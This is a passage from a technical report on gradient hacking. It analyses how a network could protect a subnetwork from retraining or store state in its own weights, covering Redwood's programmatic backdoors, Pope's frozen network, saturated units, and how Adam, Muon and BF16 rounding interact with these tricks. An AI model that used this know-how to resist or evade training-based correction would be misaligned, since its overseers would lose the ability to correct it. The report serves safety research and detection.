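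The toy penalty is badly conditioned in this way. It is steep along $x$ and nearly flat along $k$, so plain gradient descent hardly changes the strength of the penalty that protects the weight. Adam's rescaling cuts the time from 13 million steps to about 1,000, which supports Millidge's point. But the rescaling also lets Adam stay in steep regions that would throw plain gradient descent out, which Millidge did not discuss. The toy model suggests that the speedup usually matters more, as long as the weights that produce the penalty receive a consistent gradient that noise does not obscure.

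Millidge also expected developers to be able to find suspicious regions of high curvature by inspecting the Hessian or approximations to it. This takes a lot of compute for large models, so Kalra and colleagues developed critical sharpness, which needs only five or six forward passes. But critical sharpness measures curvature along the direction of the update. In plain gradient descent, it is approximately an average of the curvatures in all directions, weighted by the square of the gradient in each. A protected weight at its resting point has no gradient, so its penalty doesn't contribute to that average, however steep it is. The full Hessian would still contain the penalty, but the penalty would determine the largest eigenvalue only if no other direction in the network were steeper.

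## A network that uses SGD to write to its own weights, and why momentum breaks it

A network can also influence its updates by making deliberate errors, because every error produces a gradient. With precise enough control over its errors, a network could set some of its own weights to chosen values. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built such a network by hand in *Programmatic backdoors* (2023). The network uses one weight as memory. At each training step, it reads the weight, computes a new value from it and the current input, and makes an error that causes SGD to store the new value in the weight. Training then runs a state machine, whose next state depends on its current state and input. A self-protecting subnetwork could use such a memory, for example, to count how often a certain kind of data has appeared and behave differently after the tenth time.

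### Storing a value in one weight

Suppose a network $N(x)$ is learning to match a function $f(x)$, with the loss $\tfrac12(N(x)-f(x))^2$. Let $s$ be the memory weight, $\phi(x,s)$ the value it should take next, and $\mathrm{sg}$ a stop-gradient. The simplest version gives the network access to the right answer:

$$N(x) = \mathrm{sg}\big(f(x) - \phi(x,s)\big) + s$$

In the loss, $f(x)$ cancels:

$$L = \tfrac12\big(s - \mathrm{sg}(\phi(x,s))\big)^2, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial s} = s - \phi(x,s)$$

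SGD with a learning rate of 1 moves $s$ to $s - (s - \phi) = \phi$, so a single update stores the new value exactly.

A real network has to predict the answer, and its learning rate is much lower than 1. If $M(x)$ is the prediction, $s' = \phi(x,s)$ is the intended value and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, the network becomes

$$N(x) = \mathrm{sg}(M(x)) + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha}}\big(s - \mathrm{sg}(s')\big)$$

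When the prediction is correct, the loss is $(s-s')^2/(2\alpha)$ and its gradient is $(s-s')/\alpha$, so one step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\alpha$ moves $s$ exactly to $s'$. This loss is a smooth penalty like the one in the previous section, centred on the value to be stored. Its curvature is $1/\alpha$, half the stability limit for plain gradient descent.

Each write causes a spike in the loss. Moving $s$ by a distance $d$ requires an output error of $d/\sqrt{\alpha}$, so at a learning rate of 0.0001, a move of 1 requires an error of 100, which produces a loss of 5,000. The Redwood researchers reduced these spikes by scaling the state down. For instance, they stored a count of 7 as 0.07, which makes the loss from each write 10,000 times smaller.

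### Why it needs stop-gradients and an accurate predictor

Without the stop-gradients, training would disable the mechanism. The predictor $M$ would learn to include the deliberate error in its prediction, cancelling it, and $s$ would then receive no gradient. A counter would fail even sooner. Its next value is $\phi = s + c$, where $c$ is the amount to add, so without a stop-gradient the simplest version becomes $N = f - (s + c) + s = f - c$. This output doesn't depend on $s$, so the weight never changes.

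Redwood's network can approximate a stop-gradient with saturated units. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ rises from 0 to 1 and is flat at both ends, so $\sigma(1000(b-\tfrac12))$ passes on the value of a bit $b$ but lets almost no gradient back through. Several such units can be combined into a staircase, which does the same for a variable with more than two values. Gao had doubted that a network could learn a stable staircase. The Redwood researchers built theirs by hand, and conceded that a network would need a great deal of control over its own activations to create one.

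Two ReLUs with the same steep slope can also form a step. But the top of the step is flat only because the two slopes cancel, and SGD can change either slope separately, so this version fails in an ordinary network. (Rescaled weights offer another approximate stop-gradient.)

The predictor also has to be very accurate. If $M(x)$ differs from $f(x)$, the update becomes

$$s \leftarrow s' + \sqrt{\alpha}\,\big(f(x) - M(x)\big)$$

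At a learning rate of 0.01, a prediction error of 0.3 shifts $s$ by 0.03, or three counts if each count is worth 0.01. The shift occurs at every step, even when the state should stay the same, so the errors accumulate. Storing the state on a larger scale makes it more robust to these shifts but also makes the loss spikes larger.

### The counting and flip experiments

In the first experiment, the network classified points $(x_1, x_2)$ drawn from a normal distribution. It had to output 1 if $|x_1| + |x_2|$ was greater than 1 and 0 otherwise, while its memory weight counted the points with $x_1 > 3$. The stop-gradient was a staircase of 40 sigmoids. The researchers compared two predictors, each with four hidden neurons. One had the exact solution written into its weights, and the other had learned the task from 500,000 points. Small imperfections in the learned predictor made the count inaccurate.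 If each coordinate had a standard deviation of 1, only about one point in 740 would have added to the count, so prediction errors could have moved the weight during the hundreds of steps between counts.

The second experiment had two memory weights and used PyTorch's built-in stop-gradient. One weight counted points with $x_1 > 3$. The other counted points with $x_2 > 3$, but only once the first count had passed 10. A single output had to carry both writes, so the network combined the squared distances of the two weights from their targets into one sum $Q$, and made an error proportional to

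$$\frac{Q}{\sqrt{\mathrm{sg}(Q)}}$$

This has the value $\sqrt{Q}$, but each weight still receives a gradient proportional to its own distance from its target. The researchers then made the network change its output at an intermediate stage, when the first count was above 10 and the second was not, by adding a constant to $Q$. This changes the output and raises the loss by a fixed amount but leaves the gradients unchanged, so the network could act on its memory without altering it.

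The third experiment used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The researchers flipped a proportion $p$ of the images in each batch, and the memory weight was supposed to settle at $p$. One small convolutional network classified the digits with 94% accuracy, and another detected flipped images with 99% accuracy. Because these predictors were noisy, the researchers did not attempt exact writes. Instead, they scaled the digit classifier's output scores by a factor that depended on the gap between $s$ and its target, so that closing the gap would lower the loss. They measured $s$ after each of five passes through the data and reported that the method worked well across a wide range of strengths for this effect.

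This third result is the closest to ordinary training, but it also involves the least demanding task, because the weight only had to drift towards a fixed target, whereas the counters needed every write to be accurate.

### Batches average the writes

When a batch has more than one example, each produces its own intended value for $s$. SGD averages the gradients, so the weight moves to the average of those values. This is easy to correct for a counter. If two examples in a batch of four should each add 0.01, the average change is 0.005, and multiplying every intended change by 4 gives the right total of 0.02.

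The same correction fails for a memory that should hold the largest value seen so far. Suppose $s$ is 2 and the batch contains the values 1, 0, 6 and 10. Processed separately, these examples would set $s$ to 2, 2, 6 and 10, which average 5. Multiplying the average change of 3 by 4 moves $s$ to 14, although the right answer is 10. *Programmatic backdoors* calls a state machine "aggregatable" if adding up the changes from separate examples gives the same result, up to a known constant, as processing the examples one after another. A maximum is not aggregatable, unlike counts and proportions.

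### The learning rate is built in

The factor $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$ makes each write the right size only when the learning rate is $\alpha$. If the actual rate is $\eta$, the weight moves $\eta/\alpha$ times the intended distance.

If the target is a fixed value and the actual learning rate is more than twice the intended one, the weight diverges. At 2.5 times the intended rate, a weight that starts at 0 with a target of 1 moves to 2.5, then −1.25, then 4.375. A counter's target is always a set distance from its current value, so the wrong learning rate makes it count too fast or too slowly but doesn't make it diverge. DeepSeek's V4 schedule ends at a tenth of its peak learning rate, so under plain SGD, a counter built for the peak rate would add only a tenth of the correct amount per event at the end.

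A network could correct for this if it had the whole schedule built in and counted the training steps. It would need more storage and computation, but the schedule would not rule out the method.

### Momentum and Adam

Momentum causes a more basic problem. The table shows a memory weight that starts at 0 and has a fixed target of 1. The intended and actual learning rates are both 1, and $\beta$ is 0.9.

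| Step | SGD | Momentum, discounted sum | Momentum, running average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.9 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.81 | 0.514 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.919 | 0.773 |

With the discounted sum, the first update reaches the target. The gradient at the second step is therefore zero, but 0.9 of the first update carries over and moves the weight to 1.9. With the running average, the first update covers only a tenth of the distance, and later updates overshoot.

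Under Adam, a single write can set the direction of a weight's move but not its length, because Adam divides the update by a quantity that scales with the gradient. On the first training step, the weight moves by exactly the learning rate, whether the gradient was sized to produce a move of 1 or of 0.00001. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.95$, a weight that first receives a gradient late in training moves by about 0.45 times the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient, and then drifts to a total of about 5.8 times the learning rate if no further gradient arrives.

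*Programmatic backdoors* concludes that the method cannot be applied to SGD with momentum or to Adam. To produce the right error, the network would need access to the optimizer's stored averages for $s$. It would have to track two quantities for each memory weight, the weight's own value and the optimizer's state. The researchers thought this "seems to be impossible", but added that further research might find a way.

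### Some writes still work with momentum

That conclusion holds for the construction as the researchers described it but is too strong for some simpler uses. The calculations below are original to this report and assume a perfect predictor and exact stop-gradients.

A fixed target is the easiest case. In the table's discounted-sum column, the weight keeps swinging around 1, but the swings shrink by about 5% per step, and after about 90 steps the weight stays within 0.01 of the target. Smaller steps avoid the swings. If the actual learning rate is a thousandth of the intended one, momentum brings the weight to within 1% of the target in about 420 steps without overshooting, while plain SGD takes about 4,600. Adam also reaches the target, moving the weight by roughly one learning rate per step. The MNIST experiment also had a fixed target that the weight could approach slowly, but the post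 doesn't name the optimizer, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method works with momentum or Adam.

Counters also work with momentum. The gradient for a counter depends on the amount to add, not on the current value of $s$, so the weight never moves back towards an earlier value. The running-average form applies each count in full, spread over a few dozen steps. The discounted-sum form multiplies each count by 10, which the network can correct by making its errors ten times smaller.

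Adam updates a counter less evenly. With $\beta_2 = 0.95$, each isolated event moves the weight by the same total, but two events close together move it by less than twice that amount. Even tiny prediction errors on the other steps would spoil the count, because Adam would scale up their small gradients.

A network could even make one exact, fast write with momentum if the weight started at rest at 0. After the first step in the discounted-sum column, the weight is at 1 and 0.9 of the last update is about to carry over. Because the weight started at 0, its value equals the size of that update, so the network does not need a separate record of the optimizer's state. If the network now makes an error that gives $s$ a gradient of 0.9, the gradient cancels the carried-over movement and the weight stays at 1.

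This fails when the network overwrites an old value. A weight that has just moved to 0 may have come from 1 or from −1. The network cannot determine which from the weight's current value, so it cannot predict which way momentum will move the weight next. It would have to store the intended value in another weight until the movement dies out, or use a new weight for every write. Momentum therefore prevents the network from quickly rewriting a single weight, which it would need to do for general computation in a small memory. Slow storage, counting and single-use memory remain possible in principle.

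### Gradient descent as a general computer

Theoretical work had already shown that gradient descent updates can carry out very general computations. In *On the Computational Power of Online Gradient Descent*, Chatziafratis, Roughgarden and Wang (2018) proved that a carefully chosen list of examples, presented repeatedly in the same order, can make the weights simulate any computation that needs only a polynomial amount of memory (an amount that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size). The program is in the training data rather than in the network. The result holds even for simple models such as a support vector machine, a kind of linear classifier, or a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs.

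In their construction for the linear classifier, a weight of 1 means true, −1 means false and 0 means that the bit is not yet set. Short sequences of examples act as logic operations. The classifier's loss is $\max(0,\, 1 - y\,w x)$ for a single weight $w$, an input $x$ and a label $y$. At a learning rate of 1, an example adds $yx$ to the weight if $y\,wx$ is below 1, and otherwise changes nothing. Two examples are enough to erase a bit:

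1. The first has $x = -2$ and $y = 1$. It moves a weight of 1 to −1 and leaves a weight of −1 alone.
2. The second has $x = 1$ and $y = 1$. It moves the weight from −1 to 0.

Momentum also breaks this operation. With the discounted sum and $\beta = 0.9$, a weight that started at −1 still ends at 0, but one that started at 1 ends at −1.8. The final weight therefore depends on the bit that the examples were supposed to erase.

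The proof by Chatziafratis and colleagues depends heavily on the order of the data, since shuffling the examples would scramble the program. It is therefore more relevant to what someone who controls the dataset could do than to a self-protecting subnetwork, which does not choose its data in supervised training. The construction also depends on the learning rate, because every example is divided by $\sqrt{\eta}$, the same square root that appears in Redwood's network. If the rate decays during training, successive passes through the data run at different scales, and only a weaker version of the result holds, covering a single pass. A known amount of weight decay is less of an obstacle, because the dataset's designer can calculate how much each stored bit has shrunk.

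They also found that the method cannot work for models whose loss is quadratic in the weights, as in ordinary least-squares regression. In these models, each example changes the weights by a fixed linear rule. A chain of linear rules is still linear, so it cannot compute the logic operations that a general computer needs. Redwood's network avoids this limit because it computes the next state with its own nonlinear units.

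A second result puts the program in the network's starting weights. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *On the universality of deep learning*, showed that SGD on single examples can emulate any learning algorithm that runs in polynomial time, with almost no loss of accuracy. Their network stores bits as the signs of certain weights. The computing part always operates where its activation functions are flat, so SGD leaves it unchanged. Control neurons open or close paths from the memory weights to the output. If the network gives a wrong answer while a path is open, the update flips the sign of every weight on that path. This network also writes to its memory by making errors and needs parts that receive no gradient.

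The emulation tolerates very little noise. For $n$ inputs and $t$ training steps, the theorem allows a disturbance of up to $1/(n^2 t)$ in each weight at each step. With 100 inputs and 10,000 steps, that limit is 0.00000001.

Abbe and Sandon also proved that this generality disappears when SGD averages each noisy gradient over a large enough batch. The standard example is parity, where the task is to find a hidden subset of the inputs from labels that show only whether an odd or even number of the inputs in that subset are on. Individual examples contain enough information to solve it, but almost all of that information cancels when averaged over many examples.

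How large a batch has to be depends on the precision of the gradients. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, considered gradients between −1 and 1, rounded to multiples of $\rho$. They proved that for a batch of $b$ examples, SGD can still emulate any algorithm that learns from examples, provided that

$$b\rho < \frac18$$

With 8 bits of precision, $\rho$ is 1/256 and the batch must be smaller than 32, while 23 bits allow a batch of about a million examples. When $b\rho^2$ is large enough, SGD can do no more than an algorithm that is given only approximate averages over the data. The power of SGD between these two ranges is an open question.

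The proof shows how a network could recover a single example from batch averages:

1. Several weights record what fraction of the batch has certain properties, such as a first bit equal to 1. Each fraction is a multiple of $1/b$, so with fine enough precision, rounding gives an exact count.
2. If more than one example matches the bits chosen so far, the network picks the next bit at random, in proportion to the counts, and repeats the process on a new batch.
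3. If exactly one example matches, the fractions reveal all its remaining bits.
4. If none matches, the network tries again with another batch.

This qualifies the limit that Redwood found for batches. A single averaged write can store only a state that can be aggregated, such as a count, but a network that stores enough counts over several steps can use them to reconstruct individual examples and then run any computation on them. Abbe and colleagues also say that variable or adaptive step sizes would not change their results, because their constructions can account for them. Their proofs cover gradient descent without momentum, but their construction reserves a fresh set of weights for each step of the computation, and the same arrangement would let a network cancel momentum.

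### Whether training could produce such a network

All of these results start from a specially designed network or dataset. They show what gradient descent can do from a suitable starting point, but they don't give us reason to expect ordinary training to reach one. Abbe and colleagues stress that their networks need an extremely particular initialisation and look nothing like deep learning in practice. They also point out that even a mild restriction, such as requiring the network's initial output to be close to zero, can significantly change what gradient descent can learn.

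The Redwood researchers were also doubtful. They thought it very unlikely that early transformative AI (the first systems with very large effects on society) could build their construction, and suspected that gradient hacking would not be a major safety concern for such systems. They offered the construction as a lower bound on how efficiently the best possible design could store information through SGD. They also suggested working out how much computation an imperfect predictor allows, since a tight enough limit might rule out this behaviour in present and future models.

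## A network that SGD could not retrain: zero gradients, tiny gradients and Adam

People designed every network in the previous section. In *Meta learning to gradient hack*, Pope (2021) instead used gradient descent to find starting weights with which a network would output the constant 1, and would still output about 1 after SGD training with $\sin(x)$ as the target.

### Meta-training a flat line

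Each step of gradient descent is itself differentiable, so backpropagation can run through a whole training run to the weights it started from. Pope repeated this cycle 100,000 times:

1. Train the network on $\sin(x)$ for 70 to 120 steps of SGD, with a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 1,024 inputs. The loss is the absolute difference between the output and $\sin(x)$.
2. Measure how far the output is from 1, both before and after this training.
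3. Backpropagate that error through the training steps and adjust the starting weights to reduce it.

The network had four layers of 256, 128, 64 and 64 neurons, with ReLUs and batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's inputs to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the batch. With random starting weights, its output began to bend towards the sine within 10 steps. With the meta-trained weights, the output stayed flat for all 70 steps of a test run, though its height fell from 1.68 to about 1.

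Pope attributed the fall to the bias of the final layer, a constant that the network adds to its output and cannot shield from training. The size of the fall follows from the loss he used. While the output is above every value of the sine, the absolute error has a slope of 1 with respect to the bias. Each step therefore lowers the output by 0.01, and 70 steps take it from 1.68 to 0.98. Longer training would lower it further, towards 0 if the inputs cover whole periods of the sine. So the network resisted learning the sine's shape but could not keep its output from drifting. Meta-training had only set the starting output high enough to allow for the fall.

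### From huge weights to saturated units

Pope first thought that large weights protected the network. Some exceeded 100,000, and SGD's steps looked far too small to change them noticeably. Hubinger asked in a comment whether longer training or different settings would break the protection. Pope then tried 10,000 steps at 10,000 times the learning rate, an L2 penalty, and Rprop, an optimizer that uses only the sign of each gradient and adapts a separate step size for every weight. The network did not learn the sine in any of these tests. The L2 penalty had brought the weights back to roughly normal size, so he concluded that their size was incidental.

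The result with Rprop was a clue to the real cause. An optimizer that ignores the size of a gradient should make progress even when gradients are tiny, but it can do nothing when they are exactly zero. When Pope looked at the activations, he found that every input to the last layer of ReLUs was negative, whatever the value of $x$. If $z_i$ are those inputs, $w_i$ the weights that follow and $b$ the final bias, the output is

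$$N(x) = b + \sum_i w_i \max(0, z_i) = b$$

Each $w_i$ gets no gradient because the value it multiplies is zero. The earlier layers get none either, because every path back to them passes through a ReLU with zero slope. Only $b$ can learn. Multiplying the other parameters' gradients by 10,000 has no effect because they are exactly zero.

Leo Gao had guessed at saturation before Pope checked. In a comment on Pope's post, he described a version that anyone could build by hand and that would also survive an L2 penalty. Batch normalisation ends by multiplying each rescaled value by a trainable number and adding another. Gao suggested 0.00001 for the first and −0.01 for the second. The ReLU would then switch on only for an input 1,000 standard deviations above the batch average, and in a batch of 1,024 no value can be more than 32 standard deviations above it. An L2 penalty shrinks both numbers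 by the same fraction, which leaves the threshold where it was. (Pope reported that his own network did not rely on changes to batch normalisation.)

### Protection without information

Gao did not think such protection would help a gradient hacker much. A ReLU blocks gradients only when it passes no information, so a network can only use ReLUs to protect parts that it does not use in training. He had already found the same weakness in multiplying a subnetwork's output by zero. Saturated sigmoids, which Redwood's network used as stop-gradients, can pass one bit each. But Gao noted that modern networks rarely use sigmoid-like units, and thought a network could not learn to imitate one, because training would change the imitation.

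Another reader asked whether the network resisted the sine in particular or had just frozen. The same limit meant that it had frozen and could represent only constants. Pope began a harder version in which the network starts as a sine and has to resist becoming a constant, but he posted no results in the thread. In that version the protected part would have to pass information during training, so success would have been much stronger evidence for gradient hacking.

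A saturated unit could still affect the network's behavior after training. *Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the usual definition of a dormant neuron requires zero activation only on a particular distribution of inputs. A unit that is silent on all the training data might activate on other inputs. Saturated units could therefore protect a circuit that activates only on a rare input, but that circuit could not steer training while idle.

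Pope's trick would also be harder to carry out in current language models. Most of them use smooth relatives of ReLU, such as SiLU, which multiplies $z$ by $\sigma(z)$. At $z = -10$, SiLU's slope is about −0.0004, whereas ReLU's is exactly zero. Transformers also have residual connections, which carry the gradient around each block, so a single saturated layer does not stop the gradient from reaching the layers before it.

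### What Adam does with a tiny gradient

Under SGD, a gradient of $10^{-6}$ moves a weight 10,000 times more slowly than a gradient of $10^{-2}$. Under Adam both move it at almost the same speed. If the gradient has a constant value $g$, the averages settle at $\hat m = g$ and $\hat v = g^2$, and the size of each step is

$$\eta\,\frac{|g|}{|g| + \varepsilon}$$

In Adam, the size of the gradient matters only because of $\varepsilon$. The table compares SGD with Adam at $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$, a common setting, and at $\varepsilon = 10^{-20}$, which DeepSeek-V4 uses. The SGD column gives each step relative to the step for a gradient of $10^{-2}$, and the Adam columns give each step as a share of the learning rate.

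| Gradient | SGD | Adam, ε = 10⁻⁸ | Adam, ε = 10⁻²⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1/10,000 | 99% | 100% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 1/1,000,000 | 50% | 100% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 1/100,000,000 | 1% | 100% |
| 10⁻¹² | 1/10,000,000,000 | 0.01% | 100% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the larger $\varepsilon$, a subnetwork could protect itself fairly well by keeping its gradients below about $10^{-10}$, but with the smaller one, they would have to be near the smallest values that 32-bit arithmetic can represent. Gradients through SiLU units at −10 would be far too large in either case. SGD would train the weights behind these units roughly 2,500 times more slowly than those behind an active unit, while Adam would train them at close to full speed.

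These figures assume a steady gradient. When gradients alternate in sign, they cancel in the numerator $\hat m$ but not in the denominator, so Adam also takes small steps. Shrinking a gradient does not produce this effect, because it shrinks the steady part and the noise by the same factor.

Adam can take unusually large steps on a subnetwork when its gradients grow after being tiny for a long time. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, calculated Adam's steps for 100,000 gradients of $10^{-20}$ followed by gradients of 1. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the step rose to 6.57 times the learning rate after 12 large gradients, then fell back towards the learning rate as the second-moment estimate caught up. For any sequence of gradients, the step is at most about 7.3 times the learning rate, or about 1.16 times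 when $\beta_2$ is 0.95. *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity* (2026) found a similar effect in training that removes some weights and later grows new ones. The new weights have no gradient history, so Adam's first updates to them are too large, which may explain the brief rises in loss that followed.

Neurons whose incoming and outgoing weights are both close to zero illustrate the difference between zero and tiny gradients. *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023) calls such neurons "mutually frozen", a term from earlier work, because each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight. Suppose both weights start at $10^{-6}$, the derivative of the loss with respect to their product is $-1$, and the learning rate is 0.001. SGD needs about 11,500 steps to bring both weights to 0.1, while Adam needs about 100. If both weights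 start at exactly 0, neither optimizer ever moves them.

### Large weights with small multipliers

A network could also make its gradients small by writing a weight $w$ as a small constant $c$ times a large trainable number $u$. The state-machine network in the previous section could use this as an approximate stop-gradient. The output stays the same, so information still passes, which is an advantage over saturated units. If $g$ is the gradient that $w$ would have had, then

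$$w = c\,u, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial u} = c\,g$$

SGD changes $u$ by $-\eta c g$, and since $w = cu$, it changes $w$ by $-\eta c^2 g$. Adam changes $u$ by about $\eta$ whatever the size of the gradient, so the gradient's factor of $c$ drops out. Converting $u$ back into $w$ still multiplies the change by $c$, so $w$ changes by about $\eta c$. With $c = 0.001$, SGD trains the weight a million times more slowly than usual and Adam a thousand times more slowly.

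A slowdown of a thousand could be enough to outlast a fine-tuning run. However, the trick only works if training cannot change $c$. If $c$ is a trainable weight, its own gradient is $u g$, or $(w/c)\,g$, and SGD then changes $w$ through $c$ by

$$-\eta \left(\frac{w}{c}\right)^2 g$$

For $w = 1$ and $c = 0.001$, that is a million times faster than usual, so trying to protect the weight this way would leave it far more exposed. Adam would move it a thousand times faster than usual.

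Normalisation layers can have the same effect as a fixed multiplier. If batch normalisation follows a layer, multiplying all the layer's weights by $K$ leaves the output unchanged but divides the gradient by $K$. The weights are also $K$ times larger, so their relative change per step is $K^2$ times smaller under SGD, but only $K$ times smaller under Adam. Layers whose weights are 100,000 times their normal size would learn 10 billion times more slowly under SGD, and still a million times more slowly with a learning rate 10,000 times higher. Pope's test with the higher learning rate therefore could not have ruled out his first explanation, but the test with the L2 penalty did.

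### Muon and weak directions

Muon equalises step sizes across the singular directions of a gradient matrix, whereas Adam equalises them across individual weights. An exact Muon step is as long in a direction with singular value $10^{-6}$ as in one with singular value 1. However, *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* (2026) defines the step so that a singular value of exactly zero stays at zero.

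Muon cannot revive a saturated ReLU. If a unit is off for the whole batch, the gradients of its incoming and outgoing weights are all zero. These gradients form a complete row of one matrix and a complete column of the next, and Muon leaves a row or column of zeros unchanged. Momentum from earlier steps can keep the entries nonzero for a while. Pope's network would therefore have stayed frozen under Muon too.

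But Muon can move a single weight whose gradient is exactly zero, provided that other weights in its row and column have gradients. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 0.89 & 0.45 \\ -0.45 & 0.89 \end{pmatrix}$$

The weight at the bottom left has zero gradient, but Muon moves it half as far as the weights on the diagonal. SGD and Adam would not move it. Muon could also move an idle weight that links two units that are each in use, but never on the same training example. Zero gradients protect a weight from Muon only if they cover its whole row or column.

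In practice, Muon only approximates the operation. *NorMuon* (2025) describes the usual method, which divides the momentum matrix by its total norm and then typically applies five rounds of an approximation called Newton–Schulz. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) identifies the main limitation, which is that directions with very small singular values do not reach full strength. With the coefficients in Muon's original code, each round multiplies a very small singular value by about 3.44, or about 485 over five rounds. A direction that starts with a thousandth of the matrix's total norm therefore gets about half a full step, and one that starts with a millionth gets about 0.05% of a full step.

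This lower limit works like Adam's $\varepsilon$, except that it is relative to the gradient of the whole matrix. Shrinking that entire gradient does not help a gradient hacker, because Muon divides by its norm first. To receive smaller updates, a direction would need a weak gradient compared with the other directions in the same matrix. Writing the whole matrix as $c$ times a larger one does slow Muon, because it multiplies the effective step size by $c$, as it does for Adam.

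Work on rare data suggests that this equalising has practical effects. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) cites findings that Muon can keep dominant gradient directions from overwhelming weaker but important ones. *AMUSE* (2026) cites studies in which Muon's updates produced more balanced learning and better results on groups rare in the training data. If so, a subnetwork that rarely affects the loss would be less protected from retraining under Muon than under SGD.

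### Units that go dormant by themselves

Units can stop learning without being meta-trained to. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, a 2024 paper in *Nature*, used standard learning algorithms to train many kinds of networks on long sequences of tasks, and found that the networks gradually lost the ability to learn new tasks. Many of their units went dormant during training, and others became too similar to each other. The loss of plasticity was often severe after many tasks but sometimes absent after only a few. A modified form of backpropagation prevented it, as did an algorithm called Shrink and Perturb.

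*SingularClip* (2026) describes a mechanism much like the one in Pope's network. Dormant neurons respond to almost no inputs, so their gradients vanish and their weights stagnate. Their share of the network has grown throughout training in settings where the data keep changing, such as reinforcement learning. Deep reinforcement learning usually relies on Adam, which cannot revive a neuron once its gradient is exactly zero. Adam can even make the problem slightly worse. If a run of similar gradients has just pushed a ReLU's pre-activation below zero for every input, the gradient stops, but Adam's averages keep moving the weights in the same direction for the equivalent of another 9 to 12 full steps.

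*SingularClip* lists Adam's stored averages as a separate cause of lost plasticity, because averages from old tasks can point in the wrong direction for a new one. Researchers have reset inactive units, and sometimes part of the optimizer's state, to restore learning. Resetting the units would also destroy any subnetwork protected by saturation.

The evidence that dormant units cause the failure to learn is weaker. A survey, *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), reports that dormant units accompany plateaus in agents trained on Atari games, but that they may be only a symptom of lost plasticity. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) argues that most experiments switch tasks abruptly, and finds much less plasticity loss when tasks change gradually.

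Low activity is also a poor guide to whether a neuron is protected. *PRIME* (2026) measured both activity and gradients in a multi-agent controller. In three of the controller's four hidden layers, more neurons had almost no output than had very small gradients. Some neurons with almost no output still received large gradients, so training was still changing them. *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (2025) similarly argues for identifying inactive neurons by the size of their gradients. Gradient size is also the more relevant measure for a developer looking for protected parts of a network.

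Unlike a gradient hacker, dormant units have no goal. Ordinary training can produce units that it can no longer change, but nobody has reported that such units contain anything worth protecting.

### Updates that rounding removes

Rounding can stop a weight from changing even when its gradient is not zero. Gao suggested in *Obstacles to gradient hacking* that a network might exploit this, for instance by making gradients so small that the computer rounds them to exactly zero, which Adam cannot rescale. This would be very difficult in BF16, a 16-bit number format that is standard for large models. BF16 covers the same range as the 32-bit format, so a gradient would have to fall below roughly $10^{-38}$ before it risked being rounded to zero. In the older FP16 format, the smallest positive number is about $6 \times 10^{-8}$.

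BF16 is much coarser for small changes in a weight. Neighbouring values near a weight $w$ are about $|w|/128$ apart, so rounding to the nearest value discards any change smaller than about $|w|/256$. For a weight of 0.01, this threshold is about $4 \times 10^{-5}$, while Adam's steps in reinforcement learning are typically between $10^{-6}$ and $3 \times 10^{-6}$.

If the weights are stored only in BF16, rounding erases every such update. At a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$, it would erase most updates to weights above about 0.0008, and Miahi and Belilovsky found that 95% to 98% of the weights in five language models were larger than that. Unlike a saturated ReLU, a frozen weight still passes information. But rounding would freeze nearly all of the network along with the subnetwork, so the developers would notice that the model was not learning.

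Standard training avoids this by keeping a 32-bit master copy of each weight. The optimizer updates the master copy, and the network computes with a copy rounded to BF16. Small updates accumulate in the master copy until the rounded value changes, so rounding only delays their effect.

Even the 32-bit master copy of a weight can fail to update if the weight is large enough. Between 32 and 64, neighbouring 32-bit values are about $3.8 \times 10^{-6}$ apart. With $\beta_2 = 0.95$ and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, Adam cannot move a weight by more than about $1.2 \times 10^{-6}$ in one step, which is less than half that gap. Rounding would therefore leave a weight above 32 unchanged, unless weight decay moves it. At the peak learning rate of DeepSeek's smaller V4 model, the weight would have to exceed about 8,000 for this to happen.

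Such a weight, combined with a fixed small multiplier or a normalisation layer, could do useful work while receiving no updates from its gradient. This is the closest method in this section to a stop-gradient that works against Adam. It is easy to detect, because the median weight in the language models that Miahi and Belilovsky examined was between 0.01 and 0.02. Nobody has shown that training produces weights like this for protection.

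### How few weights reinforcement learning changes

Rounding has a large effect in reinforcement learning, where learning rates are low. Miahi and Belilovsky trained models of 0.5 to 7 billion weights on mathematics problems. About 99% of the weights received a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the BF16 weights did not change, because the updates were so small that rounding removed them. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) found that fewer than 1% of BF16 weights changed between synchronisations in a 30-billion-weight model.

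Gao and Gao (2026) measured this delay in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*. In the systems they studied, the optimizer updates the master copy while a separate BF16 copy generates the training data, and the BF16 copy lagged 50 to 150 steps behind. In one test on logic puzzles, a single optimizer step raised the accuracy of a 32-bit copy from 0.17 to 0.84, while the BF16 copy stayed at 0.19 for three steps. With Muon at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, almost no weight crossed a rounding boundary in one step, because Muon's updates are nearly uniform in size and very few are large enough.

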